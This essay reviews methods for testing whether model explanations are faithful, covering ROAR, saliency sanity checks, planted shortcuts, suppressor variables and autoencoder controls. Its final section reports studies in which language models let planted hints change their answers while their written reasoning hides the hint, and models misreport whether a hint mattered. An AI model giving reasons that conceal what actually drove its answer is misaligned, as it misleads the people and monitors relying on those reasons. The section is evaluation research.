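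The choice of replacement value can also change which explanation method scores best. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which the ranking of six attribution methods on deletion and insertion changed with the value used to replace removed pixels. *FRInGe* (2026) compared ten existing image attribution methods and found that BlurIG scored best on deletion and insertion. BlurIG computes its attributions along a sequence of increasingly blurred copies of the image, and the test also removed pixels by blurring them. *FRInGe* suggests that this match may have favoured BlurIG. On a version of insertion that also accounts for the size of the attributions, the new method proposed in *FRInGe* scored best on most of the networks tested.

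In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter et al. (2026) therefore treat these metrics as complementary evidence of what a model relies on, not as definitive measures of an explanation's quality. That seems to be the most a tester can claim after trying only one way of removing parts of the input.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed solving the problem by retraining. Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), computes an attribution for every image in the training and test sets, then replaces the highest-ranked pixels in each image with grey. The tester trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Since the new network was trained on images with grey patches, the patches should no longer cause errors just by being unfamiliar.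 The lower the network's accuracy, the better the attribution method was at finding the pixels that carried the information. For comparison, the researchers also removed pixels chosen at random and pixels chosen by a simple edge detector, two methods that don't use the network.

Several popular methods did poorly. Both plain gradients and integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from the reference input to the real one, did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine many noisy copies of an attribution, by averaging their squares or computing their variance, did far better than random.

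ROAR requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues needed 540 altered datasets, and five training runs for each setting, to evaluate 18 attribution methods on three image collections. ROAR also measures accuracy over a whole test set, so it can evaluate a method but can't check one person's explanation. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) applies ROAR to a dataset of 30,000 credit card customers with 23 features. It averages each method's attributions over all customers into one ranking, then replaces the top features for everybody. A method could do well on this test and still give many customers unfaithful explanations.

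A deeper difficulty, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that the retrained network isn't the one the attributions describe. Suppose a lender's model relies on credit utilisation, and the file also lists card balances and limits, which together determine utilisation. After the tester removes utilisation, the new model will learn to use balances and limits instead. Its accuracy won't fall, so a correct explanation of the old model will look wrong. Hooker and colleagues suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy once the last redundant feature is removed, but that only helps if the tester removes enough features to reach it.

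The demonstration of ROAR in "A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" arguably shows the same problem. The paper uses generated data with 16 features, only four of which carry any signal about the label, and tests the worst possible ranking, with those four at the bottom. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as the other twelve were removed, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until the informative features began to be removed. The paper presents this as a success for ROAR. However, all 16 features also contained a shared noise term, and a fitted linear model will generally use the twelve uninformative features to subtract that noise from the other four. The original model therefore did rely on those twelve, and removing them did harm it. A retrained model can cancel the noise with whatever features are left. So ROAR correctly showed which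 features carry information about the label, but was misleading about which features the original model used.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a way to improve ROAR scores that can't possibly improve an explanation. They blurred the attribution maps. By a theorem of information theory, processing that looks only at a map cannot add information about the network:

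$$I(Z; \tilde{A} \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X)$$

Here A is the original map, Ã is the blurred map, X is the image, Z is the network together with the attribution method, and I measures shared information. Yet blurring improved the mean ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image datasets, and another simple smoothing filter improved it in 74.

The cause seems to be the shape of what gets removed. Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle. The retrained networks identified 71% of the birds when scattered pixels were removed, but only 28% when a rectangle was. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so removing scattered pixels leaves the bird recognisable, whereas a rectangle can hide it completely. An attribution method that highlights smooth blobs will therefore score better on this kind of test,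 whether or not the network used those areas.

Song and colleagues also give a counterexample in which each image has two pixels and the label always equals the first. A heat map that always marks the first pixel, without using any network, gets the best possible ROAR score because removing that pixel leaves nothing to predict the label from. For the same reason, a lender's software that gives delinquency as the reason for denial in every letter could do well on ROAR if delinquency strongly predicts default in the lender's data.

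Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, identify negative attributions as another cause of ROAR's strange results. Imagine a network that tells wolves from huskies and treats grey fur as evidence for a wolf. ROAR removes the parts of each picture with the highest attributions first, so it removes the grey fur from the wolf pictures, where its attribution is high and positive, but leaves it in the husky pictures, where its attribution is negative. Now only the huskies have grey fur, and a new network can learn that grey fur means husky. Accuracy stays high even though every attribution was correct.

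One way around this is to ignore the sign and rank features by the size of their attributions. Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked features and remove the rest, so that a good attribution leads to high accuracy. They also replace full retraining with brief extra training of the original network, and in the version that needs the least computation, they adjust only its final classification stage. With 10% of the data and 10% of the training passes, this runs about 100 times faster than keeping the top-ranked features and retraining in full. It also leaves most of the original network unchanged, so the result more closely reflects the model being explained.

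On three small image tasks, every method Cai and colleagues tried did worse than random under ROAR, while integrated gradients consistently came first under the new tests. They count this in favour of the new tests because theory led them to expect integrated gradients to win. This reasoning is partly circular, since the purpose of a test is to check whether the theory holds for a real network. Integrated gradients also used the same reference value that the test used for removed pixels, which may have helped it, just as blurring may have helped BlurIG.

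Integrated gradients did hardly better than random on SwinT, a newer type of image network, which Cai and colleagues did not expect. This result is more convincing because it shows that the test doesn't always confirm the favoured method. Cai and colleagues suggest that effects can cancel along the method's path. For the function $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ at the point (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference, integrated gradients gives both inputs zero, although changing either one alone would change the output.

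### More natural ways to remove things

Hase, Xie and Bansal proposed another remedy in 2021, which is to train the model on inputs with random parts masked so that it has already processed inputs with gaps before testing begins. The tester can then test the same model that the explanation describes, without retraining it. But this doesn't help with a model already in use, and training with masks may change what the model relies on. Random gaps also don't resemble every gap a test will produce, such as the bird-shaped hole left when an attribution follows the outline of a bird and the tester removes those pixels.

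The shape of the region removed from an input can reveal the answer. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) credits this finding to ROAD, a variant of ROAR that avoids retraining by filling each gap with estimated values. ROAD needs much less computation, but Song and colleagues' smoothing tricks also worked on it, improving the score in 78 and 76 of 81 comparisons.

Image generators can fill a gap more realistically, for example by painting grass where a dog used to be, but part of the change in score may then come from what the generator painted. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) tried four generators when testing a seal detector. Two often produced unrealistic or incomplete fills, and a third was inconsistent. It chose the fourth by looking at the pictures, which is reasonable but doesn't establish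 that they are normal inputs for the detector. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) warns that a generator may also alter parts of the picture outside the gap. To check, it repeated its evaluation of all 19 models with a very different generator, and its main finding held.

An easier control is to have the editing program process the picture without removing anything. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes such a control. If the model's answer changes about as often after this edit as it does after an object is removed, the tester can't attribute the change to the missing object.

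With credit files, realistic filling can restore the information the tester meant to remove. A program that estimates an applicant's missing utilisation from her balances and limits will put back nearly the true figure. The file looks normal and the score doesn't change, so the tester may wrongly conclude that the model ignores utilisation. Filling in an average value instead removes the information, but that value may contradict the applicant's balances and limits. When features are closely related, the tester often can't remove the information in one of them and keep the input realistic.

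Some explanations can also be tested without removing anything. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) look for other real inputs to which the same explanation applies, and check whether the model treats them alike. They call the share that gets the same output "sufficiency", but it differs from DeYoung and colleagues' metric of the same name. Suppose all sixteen combinations of factors in the loan model are equally common. The lender then denies 75% of applicants with both H and U, 50% of those with H and D, and 25% of those with D and Q. So the pair H and U ranks first here, which it didn't on either of the earlier metrics, and D and Q goes from best to worst.

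These percentages depend on who applies. If every applicant with H and U also had a delinquency, the 75% would become 100%, so a lender might have to repeat the test when its customers change. The method also needs explanations that apply to many cases, and Dasgupta and colleagues show that verification is impossible without such repetition. Their consistency measure checks whether cases with identical explanations get identical outputs. SHAP always passes, because its numbers add up to the model's output minus a constant. But it would still pass if someone swapped the numbers for H and D in every explanation, even though most of the explanations would then be wrong.

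### Disagreement on real models

Researchers have found disagreement on real networks as well as on the loan model, which might seem contrived. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Tomsett and colleagues (2020) applied reliability tests from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, to metrics for image heat maps and found that the metrics did not measure the same notion of fidelity. Barr and colleagues (2023) documented cases where an explanation is faithful by one metric but not by another. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2025) judged some metrics "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

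Attribution methods for language models differ in how they spread their scores over a text. If a metric removes words according to those scores, it may remove much more of the text for one method than for another, which makes the comparison unfair. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for how much information each method is expected to lose. The comparison is then fairer, but a method can still do well at finding a few words that suffice and badly at finding everything the model used.

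Shanklin and colleagues prove that such conflicts can arise even in a model with four on-off features where switching a feature on never lowers the score. They construct such a model and compare three explanations of the same output.

| | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Explanation 2 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
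| Explanation 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation wins on one metric, so a developer could defend any of the three by choosing what to report.

### Different claims or unreliable measurements

Shanklin and colleagues argue that most of this disagreement is about what an explanation claims. They rewrite eight metrics in a common form:

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\,[\,\ell(\omega; s)\,]$$

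In this formula, the set of comparisons ν specifies which changed inputs count and how often each occurs. The assessment ℓ defines a good response from the model, and the aggregation 𝒜 combines the assessments into one number, usually an average.

Infidelity uses random changes to the input as the comparisons, the negative squared error of the prediction as the assessment, and the mean as the aggregation. Comprehensiveness uses a single comparison, the input without the named features, and a larger fall in score is better. Averaging the fall along a deletion curve uses the same assessment but more comparisons. Sufficiency uses the input with only the named features, and a score that stays high is better.

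The eight metrics fall into three groups. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation measure how well the attributions predict changes in the score. Metrics such as comprehensiveness test whether the output depends on the features named in a rationale, and metrics such as sufficiency test whether those features are enough to produce the output. ROAR fits none of these groups because it changes the model as well as the input.

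On this account, the tester has to settle the disagreement by deciding what the explanation claims, given what people will use it for, and choosing a metric to match, because no single metric is correct for every use. If an applicant will use the explanation to choose one entry to dispute, that metric is infidelity with one factor replaced at a time, which favours the replacement list. Choosing a metric for a real credit notice also involves legal considerations.

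The rival view is that many of these metrics are poor measures. Shanklin and colleagues reject the possibility that the metrics are different, imperfect ways of measuring one quantity, partly because their formula reproduces each metric exactly, which shows that the metrics define different quantities. That argument isn't conclusive, because different quantities can be rough indicators of the same thing, as body weight and waist size are of body fat. The researchers who proposed deletion curves and infidelity may likewise have been trying to measure the same thing and fallen short in different ways.

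In the loan model, the metrics disagree without any measurement error, which supports Shanklin and colleagues on that point. Their account fits some of the image experiments less well. The verdict on whether a network relied on certain pixels shouldn't depend on whether the tester painted them grey or blurred them. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of replacement value is part of an explanation's claim or a source of error. Blurring an attribution map doesn't make it a more accurate account of the network, so the better ROAR and ROAD scores that result are most naturally read as a fault in the measurement.

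When two metrics rank explanations differently, a tester can often find out why. She fixes the claim and the metric, then varies details the claim leaves open, such as the replacement colour, the image generator or the random seed. If the ranking changes, the metric is unreliable for that claim. If the ranking holds but the other metric still disagrees, the two are probably testing different claims. A metric that passes this check can still be wrong in the same way every time, and she needs a model whose workings she already knows to detect that.

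## Testing explanation methods where the right answer is known

Researchers can make models whose workings they already know by scrambling a trained network to erase what it learned, training a network to depend on a cue they planted, or writing a model as a formula. These models serve as controls. An explanation method should find nothing to explain in the scrambled network and should detect the planted cue in the network trained to use it. These tests avoid some of the guesswork of editing inputs, but someone still has to decide what counts as the right answer.

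### Scrambling the weights

The best-known control of this kind comes from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map is a heat map showing which pixels mattered to an image network. The test has four steps:

1. Compute the map for a photograph using the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the map again.
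3. Repeat this one layer further down each time, until every weight in the network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

They also scrambled single layers while leaving the rest intact. A map that looks the same after all the weights have been scrambled can't depend on anything the network learned.

In a companion test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

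Plain gradients and GradCAM, which draws a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer, passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, and Guided GradCAM multiplies Guided Backpropagation's map by GradCAM's. The maps from both failing methods hardly changed however much of the network was random. They also looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a photograph without using a network. A person comparing methods by eye might well have preferred these crisp maps.

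Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible in its maps after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative values disappeared almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

### How similar is too similar?

Researchers had already argued about that mixed result. In an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reported that random and trained networks produced similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied in *A Note about* (2018) that the similarity came from how Adebayo and colleagues had compared the explanations.

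The comparison ignored the signs of the values and used rank correlation, which measures how closely two maps agree on the order of the pixels. The images were handwritten digits, in which nearly 80% of pixels are black. Integrated gradients gives zero to any pixel that matches the reference input, here a black image, so most pixels got zero for every network. These shared zeros inflate the correlation. Two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if half the entries in each are set to zero in the same places.

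When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 once the output layer was random. Multiplying the same image by two unrelated sets of random numbers, as the method in effect does, gives roughly the same correlation. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reports results with and without signs, and its signed results agree. What a person sees is still in dispute, since many displays drop the signs. Sundararajan and Taly accept that visualisation needs more work.

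Another common measure, the structural similarity index or SSIM, has a different flaw. It compares small patches of two maps A and B:

$$\text{SSIM}(A,B) = \frac{2\,\bar{a}\,\bar{b} + k}{\bar{a}^2 + \bar{b}^2 + k} \times \frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B) + m}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + m}$$

Here ā and b̄ are the average values of the two patches, var and cov stand for variance and covariance, and k and m are small constants. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the score. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a method producing random noise would therefore get close to the best possible result. Gradient maps are naturally noisy, which may partly explain why they do well.

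Binder and colleagues also show that an accurate map can stay much the same after scrambling. Some networks have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. When they scrambled one layer of such a network, ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores. An explanation that changed completely would have misrepresented a network that had changed only partly. Guided Backpropagation does badly under scrambling, but in their tests it substantially outperformed plain and integrated gradients when they blurred the highest-ranked regions of an image. That evidence is only as reliable as the blurring test. They recommend using scrambling to check whether an explanation responds at all, not to rank the methods that do respond.

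Researchers disagree about where to set the threshold for a pass. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) counts two maps as similar only if their SSIM is at least 0.99. Adebayo and other colleagues later used a rule of thumb that anything above 0.75 is highly similar, so they would treat a pair scoring 0.9 as highly similar when the 2023 paper would treat it as changed.

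The task can affect the result too. In a digit image, a random network's map may highlight the digit because nothing else is there. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, avoided this problem by putting a digit and a geometric shape in the same image. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, both to 99% accuracy. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network, and both maps differed visibly from a random network's. It also passed this test when they put two photographs side by side and only one determined the label. Their evidence is mostly example maps judged by eye, but it is enough to show that the method's maps can depend on what the network has learned. The method even passed on ordinary pictures of a single digit when the network had learned to spot digits with their bottom half deleted. But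 when the network has learned to name the digit, the maps still look much like a random network's, which is a good reason not to use the method to debug that kind of network.

Later versions of the test address some of these problems. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining weather and climate models, scrambles the weights with five random seeds. It then compares the trained model's maps with the random models' maps, the random models' maps with one another, and both with the input. If two random models produce similar maps, the input is probably responsible. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) measures how much more complex a map becomes once the weights are random. A method that always produces noise should score low on this version, because its maps are as complex before scrambling as after.

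One can also run the opposite control and change something that shouldn't affect the explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) describes a test that shifts every input and adjusts the network's first layer to cancel the shift. The internal computation and the outputs stay the same, so the explanation should too.

### Planting a shortcut

Scrambling can show that a method ignores the model, but not that it finds what the model relies on. To test that ability, researchers plant a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of all children in the pre-puberty group, then trained a network to estimate bone age. They did the same with a striped pattern and a blurred background, and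 repeated the experiment on knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

To check that a network had learned a cue, the researchers added the cue to images the network had placed in other classes. They counted the network as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% of those images switched to the cue's class. For a normal network, fewer than 10% could switch for any cue.

The correct map for the tag highlights only the tag. The researchers used SSIM to measure how closely each method's map matched this target, both for networks that relied on the tag and for normal networks shown the same tagged images. A high score is good for the networks that relied on the tag, but is a false alarm for the normal ones.

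| Method | Bone age, relies on tag | Bone age, ignores tag | Dogs, relies on tag | Dogs, ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better when the network ignored the tag than when it relied on it, so the encouraging scores for networks that relied on the tag can mislead on their own. Guided Backpropagation had the best detection scores in both tasks but also the highest false alarm scores. A printed tag is full of sharp edges, so I suspect Guided Backpropagation was partly just finding edges again.

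All the methods did poorly on the blurred background, which has no distinct object to highlight. They also gave no conclusive warning on images without the cue, since a heat map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag has no reason to look at tagged images in particular. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attributions can confirm a suspicion about a visible cue, provided the engineer picks images that contain it and generates explanations for the class the cue is associated with.

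They then gave explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They saw one of three kinds of explanation, or only the predictions. SmoothGrad supplied the heat maps. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user chooses, such as "stripes". The third kind lists the training images with the most influence on a prediction. Some participants were told about possible shortcuts and the others weren't. These are the median ratings for the classifier that relied on a shortcut:

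| What participants saw | Not told about shortcuts | Told about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who knew about shortcuts and saw TCAV explanations rejected the bad classifier. But uninformed participants who saw any explanation rated it a point lower than those who saw only predictions. Uninformed participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the normal classifier a 4, so they distinguished somewhat between the two. Those who saw influential training images gave both classifiers a 3, which looks more like general caution.

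*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the wider conclusion and argues that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts effectively. It proposes a score for comparing explanation methods of any type. The two positions are partly compatible, because explanations can contain a measurable trace of a shortcut that people don't notice.

### Models written as formulas

If a model is written as a formula, we can check explanations of it against exact numbers. *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021) uses 2,000 randomly generated formulas, each a sum of separate effects. An effect can involve one feature or several, and a correct explanation has to match its value for a given input.

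The loan model has this form. Nobody can say how much of the joint penalty of 4 belongs to H, so Carmichael and Scheirer compare the whole penalty with the explanation's *total* for H and U. The Shapley values give 2 + 2 = 4, which is correct, while the replacement list gives 4 + 4 = 8. But an explanation that gave 4 to H and nothing to U would also be scored as fully correct, although the applicant might find it misleading.

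Each explanation's score was its cosine distance from the true list of numbers, which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction, 1 when they are unrelated and 2 when they point in opposite directions. The replacement list for the loan applicant has an error of only 0.05 by this measure, so a fairly serious mistake can look small.

Errors grew as the formulas gained features and interactions. SHAP did best. LIME could explain only 39% of the formulas, mainly simpler ones, which makes its average look better than it should. The tests also covered additive models trained on real data, including applications for home equity credit. On one kind of credit model, which mostly adds up smooth curves, LIME's average error was 0.949, so its explanations were almost unrelated to the truth, while SHAP's was 0.003. On a neural network built from separate parts, LIME's error was 0.193 and SHAP's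 was 0.001.

I wouldn't read too much into SHAP's win. In a model that adds up separate effects, the version of SHAP that treats features as independent is defined to return each effect minus its average, and the researchers added the averages back before comparing. The near-zero error therefore mainly shows that the software implements that definition correctly. This may also explain why a variant that allows for dependence between features had a higher error (0.111 against 0.001 on one model of house prices), which surprised the researchers. That variant shares credit among related features by design. The benchmark counts this as an error, but the variant may be measuring something different.

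Researchers can disagree about the correct explanation even when they know a model's whole formula, and the definition they choose changes which explainers pass a test. According to Stefanowski, Guidotti found in tests that explainers missed relevant features and gave others the wrong weight. Carmichael and Scheirer object to Guidotti's use of each feature's gradient as the correct explanation for tabular data, because a gradient can have the opposite sign to the feature's contribution. For example, a feature that adds x(4 − x) to a score contributes 3 when x = 3, but its gradient there is −2.

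### Should a feature get credit for removing noise?

The disagreement goes deepest for what statisticians call suppressor variables, which improve a prediction without being informative on their own. Suppose z is the weight of some jam and d is the weight of its jar, and the two are independent. A model has to predict z from two measurements:

$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The best linear model is x₁ − x₂, which gives z exactly. The model uses x₂, even though the weight of an empty jar is unrelated to how much jam was in it. If z and d vary equally, x₁ alone explains half the variation in z, x₂ alone explains none, and together they explain all of it.

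Take a case where z = 1 and d = 3, so x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3. The usual calculations give x₂ very different amounts of credit:

| Calculation | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley value of the output, reference input zero | 4 | −3 |
| Shapley share of the variation explained | 75% | 25% |
| Covariance with the output, as a multiple of the output's variance | 1 | 0 |

An explanation that leaves out x₂ would be unfaithful, because the model subtracts x₂, and replacing it with zero changes the output from 1 to 4. A developer who dropped x₂ as irrelevant would make the model much worse. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues agree in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024, revised April 2026) that a developer may want a list of every feature the model uses.

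Haufe and colleagues argue, however, that most readers want something else. A doctor who sees a feature marked as important is likely to infer that it is related to the disease. They therefore propose the statistical association property, under which a method may call a feature important only if that feature is statistically associated with the target. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals all lack this property. Their example is a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading. A doctor who sees age marked as important, but knows it doesn't matter for this disease, may then distrust a sound model. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes the same danger.

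The same problem affects audits for discrimination. An attribution can show that a hiring model gives weight to a protected attribute, but not whether the model is exploiting that attribute or removing the attribute's influence from another feature.

Removal tests can't settle whether a suppressor deserves credit, because they always favour giving it. Haufe and colleagues note that removing a suppressor inevitably makes predictions worse, so a method that credits it will look faithful. The twelve uninformative features in Hooker and colleagues' demonstration of ROAR were suppressors of this kind. Whether a change in x₂ affects the output depends on how the tester makes it. Putting the jam in a heavier jar raises both measurements and leaves the output the same, but editing only the number recorded for x₂ changes the output. Perturbation tests edit only the number, so the jar's recorded weight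 is wrong.

The last row of the table corresponds to Pattern, one of the remedies that Haufe and colleagues discuss. Pattern relates the model's output to one feature at a time, and it correctly gives x₂ a score of zero if the question is about association with the target.

I think crediting x₂ is correct as an account of the model but wrong as a hint about jam. Still, I wouldn't make the association property a general requirement. Suppose a disease occurs when a patient has exactly one of two independent genetic variants, each carried by half the population. Neither variant alone is associated with the disease, but together they determine it completely. If we required the property, a method couldn't call either variant important, even though Haufe and colleagues want explanations to help find such interactions. A better explanation would show that the model uses x₂ and what it uses it for.

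*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* says that the practical effect of this is hard to estimate and may vary a lot between fields.

### Controls for a model's internals

Labels for a model's internal features need controls too. Researchers often score a label by how well it predicts which texts activate the feature. A high score means the label fits the feature, but a label can fit perfectly even if the feature reflects nothing the model learned.

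Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the scrambled control in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* by training sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. Across model sizes and layers, the features were about as easy to label as those from trained models. This is plausibly because the structure comes from the text. Even a random network responds to the word "delinquency" with a distinctive pattern of activity, so a feature that picks out the word is easy to name.

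*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values without changing the language model. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones (higher is better). They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting concepts from a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 at changing the model's behaviour by editing features. The researchers also tested autoencoders on artificial data made from features they had chosen. The autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation in that data but recovered only 9% of the true features. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features.

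The editing result matters because intervention is the natural way to test whether a model relies on a labelled feature. Suppose an engineer labels a feature "missed payments". She can switch it off while the model processes a file with a missed payment and see whether the predicted risk falls. She should then do the same with a random feature that is equally active. If the risk falls as much, she has learned nothing from the label. She should also check files without missed payments, where switching the feature off should barely change the predicted risk.

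Some researchers build networks whose whole mechanism they know. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) created *Tracr*, which translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A method for finding circuits, which are groups of internal components that together carry out a computation, should recover the components that run each line of the program. In a network compiled from the loan rule, for example, it should find the part that combines H and U. Compiled weights are quite unlike those that training produces, so Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained the networks in *InterpBench* to follow known circuits while keeping their weights more realistic.

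### From a built model to a deployed one

A method that passes all these tests can still give false explanations of a lender's model. Carmichael and Scheirer say their benchmark can identify poor explainers but can't prove that one is faithful for all models. A model built for testing has to be simple enough, or altered strongly enough, for its builders to be sure of the correct explanation. A planted tag switches the model's prediction for more than 85% of images, whereas a deployed model might give some weight to a postcode, and only for applicants with short histories.

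Failing a test with a known answer predicts how a method will do elsewhere somewhat better than passing one does. A method that can't find a cue when the cue dominates the model is unlikely to find a faint one, although Yona and Greenfeld's results show that a failure can depend on the task.

A lender can narrow the gap by building the test from its own model and data. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* recommends simulations with realistic data from the relevant field. For instance, the lender could retrain a copy of its model on files in which an invented branch code predicts default, then check whether the explanations for that copy mention the code. If they don't, the lender shouldn't send customers explanations produced by that method. Passing the test shows only that the method can find a strong branch code in a retrained copy, and the model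 that makes the lending decisions may depend on something the test didn't include.

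## Testing the explanations that language models write

A lender that uses a language model to assess applications can ask it for a paragraph of reasons. The model writes this paragraph by the same process that produced the decision, and nothing in that process ensures that the reasons given include the deciding factors.

Removal metrics are hard to apply to explanations written in prose. For example, "The payment history raises concerns" names a feature but doesn't assign it a number, and it leaves open whether the lender would have approved the loan without it. The tester has to work out what the explanation implies about the model's behaviour, then check whether the model behaves that way. Because a model writes its chain of thought before answering, the tester can also alter that text and see whether the answer changes.

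### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert. These features shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned the features.

The tester first records the model's answers to a set of multiple-choice questions. She then adds a hint that points to a different option, for example "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and asks again. She keeps only the cases where the answer moves to the hinted option, and checks whether the text acknowledges the hint:

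$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{answers that move to the hinted option, with text that acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all answers that move to the hinted option}}$$

Suppose that 40 of 100 answers switch to the option a hint suggests, and 10 of the 40 explanations for those answers mention the hint. The mention rate is 25%. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so some of those answers would have changed without the hint. If the tester repeats the questions without the hint and 8 answers switch to the same option, the hint probably caused only about 32 of the 40 changes. If all 10 mentions belong to those 32, the corrected rate is 31%.

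The rate also ignores false alarms. A model that credited the hint in every text would score 100%, including for answers the hint had nothing to do with. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, therefore use a score that counts both kinds of case. A second model, the monitor, reads the text and judges whether the hint changed the answer. Recall is the share of real changes it catches, and specificity is the share of unaffected answers it correctly leaves alone:

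$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}$$

Suppose the monitor in the invented example relies entirely on what the texts state, and 3 of the 60 texts for unaffected answers wrongly credit the hint. Recall is then 25%, specificity is 95%, and the G-mean is 0.49. A model that always credits the hint has a G-mean of zero because its specificity is zero.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) showed models their own answers to questions containing a hint and asked whether removing the hint would change the answer. Qwen3-8B, a small model, answered yes almost every time, whether or not the hint had mattered. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B nearly always answered no. A tester who looked only at cases where the hint had mattered would have rated the small model as almost perfectly candid.

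### Results with planted hints

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models acknowledge hints that change their answers, using six kinds of hint on two sets of exam questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged these hints 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Explanations that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer explanation is not evidence of a more honest one.

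Young repeated the test on DeepSeek-R1 and 11 other openly available reasoning models, some released in late 2025 or early 2026. Across 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint, the hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and models acknowledged sycophancy hints, which exploit a tendency to agree with the user, only 53.9% of the time.

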